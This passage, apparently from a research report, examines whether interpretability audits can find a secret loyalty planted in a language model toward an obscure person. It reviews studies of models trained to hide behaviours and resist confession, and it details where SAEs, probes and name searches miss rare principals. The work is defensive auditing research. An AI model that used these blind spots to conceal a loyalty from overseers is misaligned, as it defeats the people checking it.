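Templeton and colleagues conclude that an SAE would need about a billion latents in use to have one for a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens. By this rule, the largest dictionary, with 12 million latents in use, would have latents for concepts mentioned at least about 170,000 times in a corpus of 2 trillion tokens. To have a latent for a person mentioned 1,000 times in that corpus, a dictionary would need 2 billion latents in use, and for a person mentioned 50 times, it would need 40 billion.

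These figures come from extending a rule fitted to elements, cities, animals and foods far beyond the range the researchers tested, and to people, whom they didn't test. The threshold is also gradual, so some concepts well below it had latents. Still, the threshold is far above the frequencies at which other kinds of representation appear. In the larger OLMo model, for instance, linear maps for a relation were nearly perfect once its pairs of names co-occurred about 1,000 times on average.

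The model and the SAE were trained on very similar mixtures of text, so the study can't show which matters, a concept's frequency in the model's training data or its frequency in the SAE's. If a concept is rare in both, the model may represent it weakly, and the SAE may also see it too rarely to learn it.

### Names missing from the training sample

Researchers usually train an SAE on much less text than the model's pretraining corpus. If a name appears *k* times in a corpus of *T* tokens, a random sample of *S* tokens will contain it *kS*/*T* times on average. For example, if a name appears 50 times in a corpus of 2 trillion tokens, a sample of 10 billion tokens will contain it 0.25 times on average, and there is a 78% chance that the sample won't contain it at all. A name with 1,000 mentions would appear about five times.

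| Tokens used to train the SAE | Name with 50 mentions | Name with 1,000 mentions | Name with 100,000 mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 million | 0.01 | 0.25 | 25 |
| 2 billion | 0.05 | 1 | 100 |
| 10 billion | 0.25 | 5 | 500 |

Published SAEs have often been trained on the smaller sample sizes. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, trained theirs on 500 million tokens. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, used SAEs trained on 2 billion tokens, drawn only from the first 128 tokens of each document. An SAE trained that way could learn a feature for an engineer from her byline, but not from a list of attendees at the end of a conference report.

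Five appearances are probably too few for a latent to form. Templeton and colleagues reason that if an SAE needs some fixed number of examples to learn each concept, the amount of training text must grow in proportion to the number of concepts it learns. They don't estimate how many examples it needs.

SAEs trained on images fail on rare concepts in the same way. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared an SAE's latents with human labels on a collection of bird photographs. Very few of the birds had purple underparts, and the latent that best matched this label retrieved four images, none of which showed purple underparts. The paper attributes this to the SAE having too few examples to learn a dedicated latent.

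### Wider dictionaries

Adding latents does uncover rarer concepts. Templeton and colleagues found a group of earthquake latents in their two larger dictionaries that had no counterpart in the smallest. But many of the added latents divided up concepts that smaller dictionaries already covered. The smallest dictionary had one latent for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven.

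*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a common pattern in which larger dictionaries contain many narrower versions of existing latents instead of new concepts. General latents can also develop gaps. For example, a latent that is active on all numbers may stop responding to dates once dates have their own latent. An auditor who checks a general latent for government ministers could therefore miss the best-known ministers, because they have their own latents.

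Latents in wider dictionaries are also less sensitive, meaning they respond less consistently to text that fits their descriptions. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) found that average sensitivity in the Gemma Scope SAEs fell as dictionaries grew, even after adjusting for how often the latents were active. The larger number of rare latents in wider dictionaries therefore doesn't fully explain the drop. A latent for an obscure engineer in a very wide dictionary might be inactive on some sentences that mention her.

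A larger dictionary also makes it easier to find a false match. When *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* compared labels with the latents of untrained SAEs, the matching scores rose steadily as the dictionaries grew from 128 to 4,096 latents. With millions of latents, an auditor will probably find one that just happens to be active on a given name. She would need to test it on new sentences and similar names before treating it as a representation of that person.

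### Dictionaries for one subject

Instead of adding latents, researchers can train an SAE on text in which the rare concepts are more common. Muhamed and colleagues start with a small set of example texts, search the pretraining corpus for similar documents, and continue training an existing SAE on those documents. For physics, they started with about 9,000 tokens of examples and found 13.9 million tokens of related text.

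A token counted as represented by an SAE if it was among the ten tokens whose probability some latent raised most. By this measure, the specialized SAE represented many more of the rare tokens in physics papers than an SAE given further training on general web text. Dense retrieval worked better than BM25 as the search method, especially on physics text of a different kind from the examples.

Muhamed and colleagues also tested specialized SAEs on a classifier that predicts a person's profession from a biography. The classifier had been trained only on male professors and female nurses, so it relied heavily on gender. They switched off the SAE latents most responsible for this reliance, then measured accuracy separately for male and female professors and nurses. Accuracy for the lowest-scoring of these four groups was 76.0% with general SAEs and 88.5% with SAEs specialized on 8 million tokens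 of text that they had found using just five example biographies.

Some of this advantage was easy to get in other ways. When the researchers retrained the classifier after switching off the latents, the figures were 89.0% and 89.5%. But in a harder test with dictionaries an eighth as wide, accuracy on the worst group was 48.6% with the general SAEs and 78.8% with the specialized ones. Specialized training can therefore make up for much of the loss from using a small dictionary. They used labeled data without the gender imbalance to choose how many latents to switch off, and an auditor might not have such data.

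They also changed the training loss. The usual loss averages over all tokens, so a large error on a rare token hardly affects it. Their tilted loss gives more weight to the worst errors:

$$\tilde{\mathcal{L}} = \frac{1}{t} \log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{t\mathcal{L}_i}\right),$$

where ℒᵢ is the loss on token *i* in a batch of *N* tokens. If four tokens have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5, their average is 2. With *t* set to 10, the tilted loss is about 4.9, so training concentrates on the token with the loss of 5. In a test with a very small model and only 64 latents, this reduced errors on rare tokens and slightly increased the average error. Muhamed and colleagues describe the result as better at detecting rare concepts but less precise at controlling them.

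Specialized dictionaries also did better on medical text. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained SAEs on Gemma 2 using about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. These SAEs explained roughly 15% to 20% more of the variance in hidden states than Gemma Scope SAEs of comparable size, and had latents for concepts such as infectious mononucleosis. The comparison favors the medical SAEs because it used the kind of text they were trained on. It also doesn't test rare names, because a disease that is rare in general text may be common in medical exams.

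If 13.9 million tokens of selected text included all 50 mentions of an obscure engineer, her name would appear once in about 280,000 tokens instead of once in 40 billion. But to select that text, an auditor would need access to the corpus and would have to know her name or the kind of document that mentions her. Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on good starting examples. A specialized SAE therefore loses part of an ordinary SAE's advantage over a probe.

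### Latents that change from run to run

Two SAEs trained on the same hidden states can end up with different dictionaries if their weights start from different random values. Song and colleagues measured how different by training SAEs with 16,384 latents several times on Pythia-160M, a small open model. They paired each latent in one dictionary with a counterpart in another and calculated the cosine similarity of their directions. These are their results for TopK SAEs, which keep only a fixed number of the most active latents for each token:

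| Activations per million tokens | Latents | Average similarity between runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

Low similarity usually meant that the paired latents represented different things. Song and colleagues had a language model describe each latent in a sample of pairs and rate how alike the descriptions were from 1 to 10. Pairs with a similarity above 0.58 scored 8.3 on average, while those below 0.11 scored 1.7.

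Experiments with synthetic data suggest why rare latents are less stable. Researchers created 800 features in ten groups, made some groups much more common than others, and trained an SAE with only 80 latents. Each group received latents in proportion to its frequency raised to the power 1.4, so a group twice as common as another received about 2.6 times as many. The SAE had too few latents to cover the rare groups, so different runs could learn different features from them.

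Even the rarest latents in the table fire more often than obscure names appear. A name with 50 mentions in 2 trillion tokens occurs 0.000025 times per million tokens, which is 4,000 times less often than the lower end of the rarest band. If a latent for such a name formed, another training run would probably not reproduce it.

An auditor could train several SAEs and search all of them, since one may have a latent for a name when the others don't. A latent that appears in only one SAE would need more checking, because it could be an artifact of that training run.

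### A missing latent and a missing representation

A dictionary can miss names that the model has stored. The clearest example is the London boroughs, where the researchers could not find latents for some boroughs whose names Claude 3 Sonnet had stored.

A model can also represent a concept through a combination of latents. In an example from Templeton and colleagues, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. An engineer's name might activate latents for French surnames and for computer scientists, and the latent that marks unfamiliar names. These latents could together describe her fairly well without distinguishing her from a colleague.

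Other information ends up in the error, the part of the hidden state that the SAE fails to reconstruct. O'Neill and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a linear function of the hidden state can predict much of this error, which suggests that the error contains features the SAE hasn't learned. The theoretical paper *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that SAEs shrink or lose features that overlap heavily with others. In one example, two features with true values of 1.0 and 0.8 come out as 0.2 and 0. If training leaves rare names more crowded together than common ones, as Badhe and colleagues suggest, the rare names would be the most likely to disappear this way.

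An auditor can test where the information is by replacing the hidden state at the last token of a name with the SAE's reconstruction and letting the model continue. O'Neill and colleagues use the same kind of substitution to measure how much an SAE's errors harm a model's predictions in general. If the model can pick the engineer's employer from a list with the original hidden state but not with the reconstruction, the SAE has lost something the model uses. If it succeeds with both, the information is in some combination of latents. If it fails with both, the model may not have stored the fact, or may be unable to produce it when asked that way.

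Probes don't need a feature dictionary. To test whether the model represents the engineer's employer, a researcher can train a probe to predict employers from the hidden states of well-documented people, then apply it to her name, so the probe's training data doesn't need to mention her. A probe trained to distinguish her name from other names would reveal much less about what the model represents, because it could succeed by detecting the name's tokens even if the model had no information about her.

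Probes also have weaknesses. Each one needs labeled examples, whereas a single SAE training run provides millions of latents. Templeton and colleagues compared the two by building simple probes from the same few examples they had used to find certain latents, subtracting the hidden states for negative examples from those for positive ones. They couldn't interpret any of the resulting directions from the text that activated them most. Adding the directions to the hidden state usually didn't change the model's behavior as expected, even where steering with latents had worked. They note that this result, from probes built with a handful of examples, doesn't show that probes are less useful in general.

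## Searching for a hidden loyalty to someone little known

Even if a sparse autoencoder has no latent for a little-known engineer, an auditor can give the model the engineer's name and examine the hidden state directly. The auditor can also list the plausible principals of a secret loyalty and repeat this for each name.

### A search by name

The auditor first lists the possible principals. She then learns a direction for "favored" from cases where she knows whom a model favors, and measures the model's hidden state for each candidate along that direction. Finally, she compares each candidate's score with the scores of similar people who are unlikely to be the principal. A name's rarity can cause a different problem at each step.

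If the auditor takes her list from news reports, Wikipedia or the model's own answers, she will leave out most people who rarely appear in text. If she works with the developer, she can use its staff list and its records of who has access to training systems, which would include the engineer however rarely her name appears online. An outside auditor may have only public sources. The auditor also needs to know something about each person, because the model may connect a name with someone else, as OLMo 3 seems to have done with the actor Barry Sobel.

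To learn the direction, the auditor needs examples of favored names. A suspect model offers few that she can verify, so she would probably use test models that researchers have trained to favor a known principal. She averages the hidden states at the favored names and subtracts the average for names that the models treat neutrally. A candidate with hidden state **h** then gets a score *s*:

$$\mathbf{d} = \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{favored}} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{neutral}}, \qquad s = \mathbf{d} \cdot \mathbf{h}.$$

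If the favored names are all famous and the neutral ones are not, the direction will partly measure fame. Brzezinka obtained a familiarity direction in almost the same way, from famous and lesser-known names. Suppose a name's score is the model's favor toward the person plus 0.8 times the model's familiarity with the name. A famous politician with favor 0 and familiarity 3 scores 2.4, while an engineer with favor 2 and familiarity 0 scores 2. The politician ranks higher even though the model is loyal to the engineer. The auditor can reduce this error by choosing neutral names as famous as the favored ones.

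Even a direction that cleanly detects loyalty to one name may not work for another. The only evidence on this comes from *LoyalLens*, a small project published as a code repository without peer review. It trained pairs of 1.5-billion-parameter models on the same prompts, with answers that favored a fictional principal in one model and neutral answers in the other. The two sets of training data differed by only about 120 tokens. A probe distinguished the two models' hidden states perfectly (AUROC 1.00), even on prompts that never mentioned the principal, but the direction learned for one principal did not work for another.

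All the principals in *LoyalLens* were fictional, so differences in fame can't explain the probe's failure to transfer. An auditor who learns a direction from a loyalty to one president may have as much trouble applying it to another president as to an engineer. The result doesn't rule out the search, because the probe distinguished between two models, but the auditor wants to distinguish between names in one model. A direction learned for that purpose might transfer better, but *LoyalLens* didn't test this.

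Comparing candidates with controls raises the problem of noise. Names get different scores for reasons unrelated to loyalty, such as the nationality that a surname suggests, and a name's score also varies with the sentence around it. If the auditor averages each name's score over *n* sentences, the variance of the result is

$$\sigma^2 = \sigma^2_{\text{names}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{sentences}}}{n}.$$

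With a standard deviation of 1 between names and 2 between sentences, the total standard deviation is about 2.2 for one sentence and 1.1 when averaged over 16. Adding more sentences can't bring it below 1. To reduce the variation between names, she has to choose controls that resemble the candidate. For the engineer, these would be colleagues with similar jobs and names who appear about as often in the corpus.

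The length of the list matters too. An earlier estimate was about 25 high-priority principals and 500 to 2,000 low-priority ones, mainly technical insiders. Suppose the scores of innocent candidates follow a normal distribution and the principal's true score is 3 standard deviations above their average. The auditor sets a threshold at which she expects one false alarm.

| Names on the list | Threshold, in standard deviations | Chance of finding the principal |
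|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.75 | 89% |
| 500 | 2.88 | 55% |
| 2,000 | 3.29 | 39% |

An insider would therefore be harder to find than a head of state even if the model represented both equally well. If the auditor can investigate 20 false alarms on the longest list, the threshold falls to 2.33 and her chance of finding the principal rises to about 75%.

### Why a little-known principal could be missed

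The search relies on what the model learned about each candidate in pretraining. For a rare name, the hidden state may contain only what the parts of the name suggest. Linear maps may also fail, and feature dictionaries usually have no latent for the person. A direction learned from famous principals might therefore not work for an engineer with 20 mentions in the training data, because the model may represent too little about them.

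If the model represents a principal weakly, its hidden state for her name might also be mostly the same as for her colleagues' names. When the model represents two engineers with similar surnames almost identically, both may get a high score, or the signal may be too small to stand out from the controls, in which case the auditor would clear the right name even though it was on the list.

All of this evidence describes models before anyone has trained a loyalty into them. Making a model loyal to the engineer would require further training, which could change how the model represents her. So the argument for a blind spot depends on how much the training adds to that representation and whether the auditor's tools can detect the change.

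### Audits of models with planted behaviors

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison of auditing tools so far to include a secret loyalty. The researchers trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have hidden behaviors, planting each of 14 behaviors in four models with different training. One behavior was a secret loyalty, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess.

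An investigator agent, a language model that plans and carries out its own tests, then examined each model. It could always chat with the model and change the model's instructions, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. After each investigation, it made ten guesses about the hidden behavior and succeeded if any was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 investigations for each combination of model and tool.

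With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The most useful tools did not use the model's internals. For example, one used a second model to write many text fragments for the target model to continue without chat formatting, which raised the success rate to 58.0%.

The five internal tools helped less. They included sparse autoencoders and activation oracles, which are models trained to describe another model's hidden states in words. In the easiest group of models to audit, which had learned their behavior from documents describing it, internal tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. For models that had learned from example conversations, with the same training against confession, success rose only from 33.5% to 34.4%. In the two groups best trained not to confess, internal tools lowered success by 3 to 4 percentage points. One tool, which steered models toward honesty,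 made them admit to faults they didn't have and misled the agent.

These results don't show how well a search by name would work. The internal tools examined hidden states on 50 general prompts, such as questions about the model's goals, and did not test a list of possible principals. The sparse autoencoders also came from the original Llama model, so their dictionaries predated the planted behaviors.

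An older dictionary can still help if the hidden behavior involves a common subject. In models trained to be skeptical of AI regulation, the agent found the behavior in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with the sparse autoencoder, which already had latents for AI governance and regulation. A loyalty to an engineer might activate only latents for surnames or software, which would give the agent little reason to ask about her.

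*AuditBench* can't show whether fame affects how easily a hidden loyalty is found, because the loyalty it tests is to Russia, which is among the most frequently mentioned entities in any large corpus. Its loyalty models are also a weak test of the tools. Sheshadri and colleagues report that ordinary prompting often fails to reveal the loyalty, and they used loyalty models, among others, to tune the tools before the main comparison.

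Before running the experiments in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) tested smaller versions of 13 of these models, based on Qwen3-14B. To pass, a model had to show its behavior on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than ordinary Qwen3-14B. Seven passed, but the Russia model did not. If a tool fails to find a loyalty in such a model, that may be because the model rarely acts on it.

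*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* reports that auditors without access to a model's internals were better at detecting its hidden loyalty once they knew which politician it favored, but detection remained low overall.

A newer method may reduce the need for a list of names. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) trained small sets of extra weights that make a model report behaviors it has learned, and found that they identified the hidden behaviors in *AuditBench* better than any tool in the original comparison. If the model were loyal to someone little known, it would have to produce her name unprompted, which models often can't do for rare names. Training the model on many texts about her might make this possible, but the *AuditBench* loyalty doesn't test that.

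### What loyalty training adds

The best reason to doubt the blind spot is that training a model to favor someone usually adds many mentions of that person. Slocum and colleagues found that enough documents can implant a firm belief in a large model. In Zucchet and colleagues' experiments, however, brief fine-tuning taught small models almost nothing about new people.

*AuditBench* shows that later training can give a strong effect to a name that had no associations from pretraining. Half of its models learned their behavior from 40,000 documents about PRISM-4, an invented AI model from an invented company. When Sheshadri and colleagues then told these models that they were PRISM-4, the models behaved as the documents described. But PRISM-4 is the identity the model takes on, not a person it favors, so the example doesn't show that training can make a model loyal to a little-known person.

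The fictional principals in *LoyalLens* are closer to the engineer's case. Pretraining data never mentioned them as principals, yet the loyal models were easy to distinguish from their controls. Given these two results, a principal probably doesn't have to be famous for a loyalty to leave a detectable trace.

Tools built before the loyalty training may still fail to detect the trace. An older feature dictionary won't gain a latent for the engineer, however many of the new training documents mention her. The auditor would have to train a new dictionary on the current model, with text that includes the engineer's name. Probes are easier to update, because the auditor can train them on the current model's hidden states for the names on the list.

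A model also needs to know little about someone to favor them. It only has to recognize the name and respond to it differently, and models often recognize people about whom they can recall almost nothing. *LoyalLens* tested how simple a preference can be by asking its models to make decisions that affected the principal and checking whether they favored her more when she stood to gain more. The models favored her, but the preference did not grow with her potential gain. The same result appeared in a second family of small models.

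This weakens the claim that a model can't be loyal to someone it has learned little about, but it doesn't make the engineer easier to find. If the model only needs to recognize her name, loyalty training may add just one new association to a hidden state that otherwise resembles those of her colleagues. The auditor would then be looking for a smaller change than if the model had also learned her biography.

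A model that knows little about an engineer is limited in what it can do for her. To favor Russia in policy discussions, a model has to work out which policies serve Russian interests, and it can draw on a huge amount of text about the country. It would have much less information about the engineer, unless later training or the conversation supplied it. A loyalty to her might therefore be cruder, with the model praising her work when her name comes up but missing less obvious chances to help her. An auditor can look for such behavior by giving the model pairs of decisions that differ only in whether they name the engineer or a colleague.

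A loyalty may also attach to a role or group instead of a name. In one *AuditBench* behavior, Contextual Optimism, the model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treats everyone else normally. The users say where they work, so the model doesn't have to recognize them individually. No internal tool helped the agent find this behavior.

The agent did much better with a tool that made the model write messages as if it were the user, finding the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. In some of these messages, the user claimed to work at Anthropic, which led the agent to compare how the model treated people from different companies.

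Job titles, companies and groups belong on the auditor's list alongside names, because a search by name would miss a loyalty to a role if the model hasn't linked the role to the person who holds it. Rarity may matter less for these entries, since "chief executive" is a common phrase even if the person in the post is obscure.

A model that learned nothing about its principal in training can still use a description of her in the conversation. An auditor who tests only the name would see no reaction in that case. The auditor can run each test twice, once with the name alone and once with the name and a short description of the person's job and employer, and do the same for the controls. If only the description changes the score, the model may favor the employer or the role, which the auditor can test by pairing the same description with a colleague's name.

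### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Model comparison avoids several of these problems because it measures what training changed. If the auditor has a version of the model from before the training she suspects, she can score every name in both versions and subtract. A name's fame, nationality and ordinary associations affect both scores in much the same way, so most of the variation between names cancels out.

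An auditor can also look for changes without a list of names. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models fine-tuned for narrow purposes, such as teaching them a false fact about baking. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 ordinary web texts and averaged the difference between their hidden states at each of the first five tokens. They converted these averages into words, and also added them to the fine-tuned model's hidden states to see what it would write.

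The differences often revealed the subject of the training even though the web text was unrelated to it. One model had been trained on sequences of numbers that gave it a liking for cats, and the words recovered from the difference included "cat" and "kitty". An agent that had these results and could ask the models up to five questions identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of them. Without the results, the best agent identified it for 39% after 50 questions. The agent with the results also got most of the details right for 30% of the models, compared with 1% without them.

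These clear traces seem to depend on narrow training. Minder and colleagues argue that when every training example has the same subject, a model can lower its loss by always shifting its hidden states toward that subject. They found minimal traces or none in models fine-tuned broadly into chat assistants. The 91% result is therefore weak evidence about a loyalty learned from a small part of a developer's ordinary training. None of the 33 models had learned to favor a person, and cats are a far more common subject than a little-known engineer.

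Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare outputs instead of hidden states. For each position in a text, they take the score the fine-tuned model gives to each possible next token and subtract the original model's score:

$$\Delta^v(\mathbf{x}) = \ell^v_{\text{after}}(\mathbf{x}) - \ell^v_{\text{before}}(\mathbf{x}),$$

where *v* is a token, **x** is the text so far and ℓ is the score before conversion to a probability. They record the 100 tokens whose scores rose most at each position, then rank tokens by how often they appear in these lists. About 1,000 passages of 30 tokens each are usually enough.

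They tested this on a Llama model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about the preferences of reward models, the systems that grade a model's answers during training. The model had also been trained to hide these beliefs. The highest-ranked tokens related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs. "Kotlin", a programming language in one of the beliefs, ranked fifth, and "chocolate", from a belief about recipes, ranked eighth. A belief about colors in Spanish answers appeared only when they used Spanish or multilingual text. An auditor looking for a loyalty to a company's engineer might therefore run the comparison on text about that company and its products.

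An obscure name would be harder to identify from such a list than "chocolate", because the method ranks single tokens and a rare name usually spans several. In one test, Kocher and colleagues compared a model before and after training on documents that mentioned invented products such as "CodeGuard" and "PulseGuard". The results included "guard" but not the full names. An auditor who saw only a piece of a surname might not recognize it.

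She could get around this by returning to her list of candidates and measuring how much training changed the probability of each full name:

$$\Delta_c = \log p_{\text{after}}(\text{name}_c) - \log p_{\text{before}}(\text{name}_c).$$

A hidden loyalty to someone little known could be easier to detect because the person's name is rare. If training raises the probability of a little-known engineer's name in some sentence from 0.001% to 0.1%, its natural log probability rises by about 4.6. If training raises the probability of a president's name from 1% to 1.5%, the log probability rises by only about 0.4, although the probability rises by more percentage points. This is only an arithmetic argument, and a loyalty could change how a model treats the engineer without making it mention her more often.

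Other forms of comparison still require the auditor to guess the loyalty. Kane and colleagues briefly train a copy of the suspect model on obvious examples of a suspected behavior, letting only a small part of its weights change, typically 3% to 25%. A model that already has the hidden behavior learns to show it openly with fewer trainable weights than a model without it. In their first experiment, ten kinds of prompting couldn't distinguish five models with hidden behaviors from their controls, but this method could. It also distinguished the original Qwen from all seven *AuditBench* models that passed the researchers' check, using training examples related to the hidden behavior but not identical to it.

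Kane and colleagues did not test their method on a loyalty, because the Russia model failed their check. To use the method, an auditor would write a set of examples of a model openly favoring each candidate, train the audited model on each set, and see which sets it learns fastest. With 2,000 candidates, this would take at least 2,000 training runs. A model might learn to favor a famous person faster because it already recognizes the name, so each candidate would need controls of similar fame.

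When the suspect model has no earlier version, an auditor could compare it with a different model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) does this with crosscoders, which learn one dictionary of features for two models and show which features only one of them has. The paper recommends crosscoders as a first step toward finding differences nobody thought to look for, and says that other tests must confirm the results. A crosscoder will probably miss rare names for the same reasons as a sparse autoencoder, since it also learns a dictionary of limited size from a sample of text.

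Auditors can therefore best deal with the problem of rarity by comparing the model with an earlier version, if they have one they trust. This method has worked best when training was narrow, and none of the published tests described here involved a little-known person.

### A test that would settle the question

A brief literature search found no experiment that varies how often a principal appeared in pretraining and measures whether auditors can still find the loyalty. Researchers could run one with a model whose pretraining text is public, such as OLMo 3, because they could count the mentions of each possible principal, preferably by entity linking.

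The principals should be people of the same type. Elected politicians would work well, because they range from village councillors to heads of government. Researchers could sort them into groups with, for example, about 10, 1,000, 100,000 and 10 million mentions, and add a group of invented politicians with none. Within each country, they would match the groups as closely as possible on gender and name length in tokens.

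The later training would then be the same for every principal, with the same number of examples and only the name and a few personal details changed. The loyalty can be harmless, such as a tendency to praise the person's speeches. For each loyal model, researchers would also train a control on the same prompts with neutral answers, as *LoyalLens* did. Comparing the two would separate the effect of learning to favor someone from the effect of reading about them.

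Before any audit, researchers would have to check that the loyalties are equally strong. A model might learn to favor a president more readily than a councillor, and auditors would then find the president more often for a reason unrelated to their tools. The check that Kane and colleagues used would work here, and researchers would report results separately for any group in which many models fail it.

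Auditors who don't know which models are loyal would then rank 200 candidates of similar fame with each method separately. The methods should include a search by name with a direction learned from famous principals, the same search with one learned from obscure principals, a sparse autoencoder trained before the loyalty training, and a comparison with the model's earlier version. For each method and group, researchers would report how often the true principal ranks in the top ten and how often auditors wrongly call a control model loyal.

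If detection gets worse for rarer names with the older sparse autoencoder and the direction learned from famous people, but not with model comparison, the problem is in those two tools, and auditors can avoid it by choosing different ones. If detection gets worse with every method, little-known principals are hard to find even after loyalty training has mentioned them many times. If rarity makes no difference with any method, loyalty training matters more than anything the model learned about the person earlier.

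With ten principals in each of the five groups, the test would take 100 models, including controls, and could probably detect a drop from 90% to 50% between two groups. A drop from 90% to 70% could easily be chance at that size, and detecting it would take about 40 principals per group, or 400 models.
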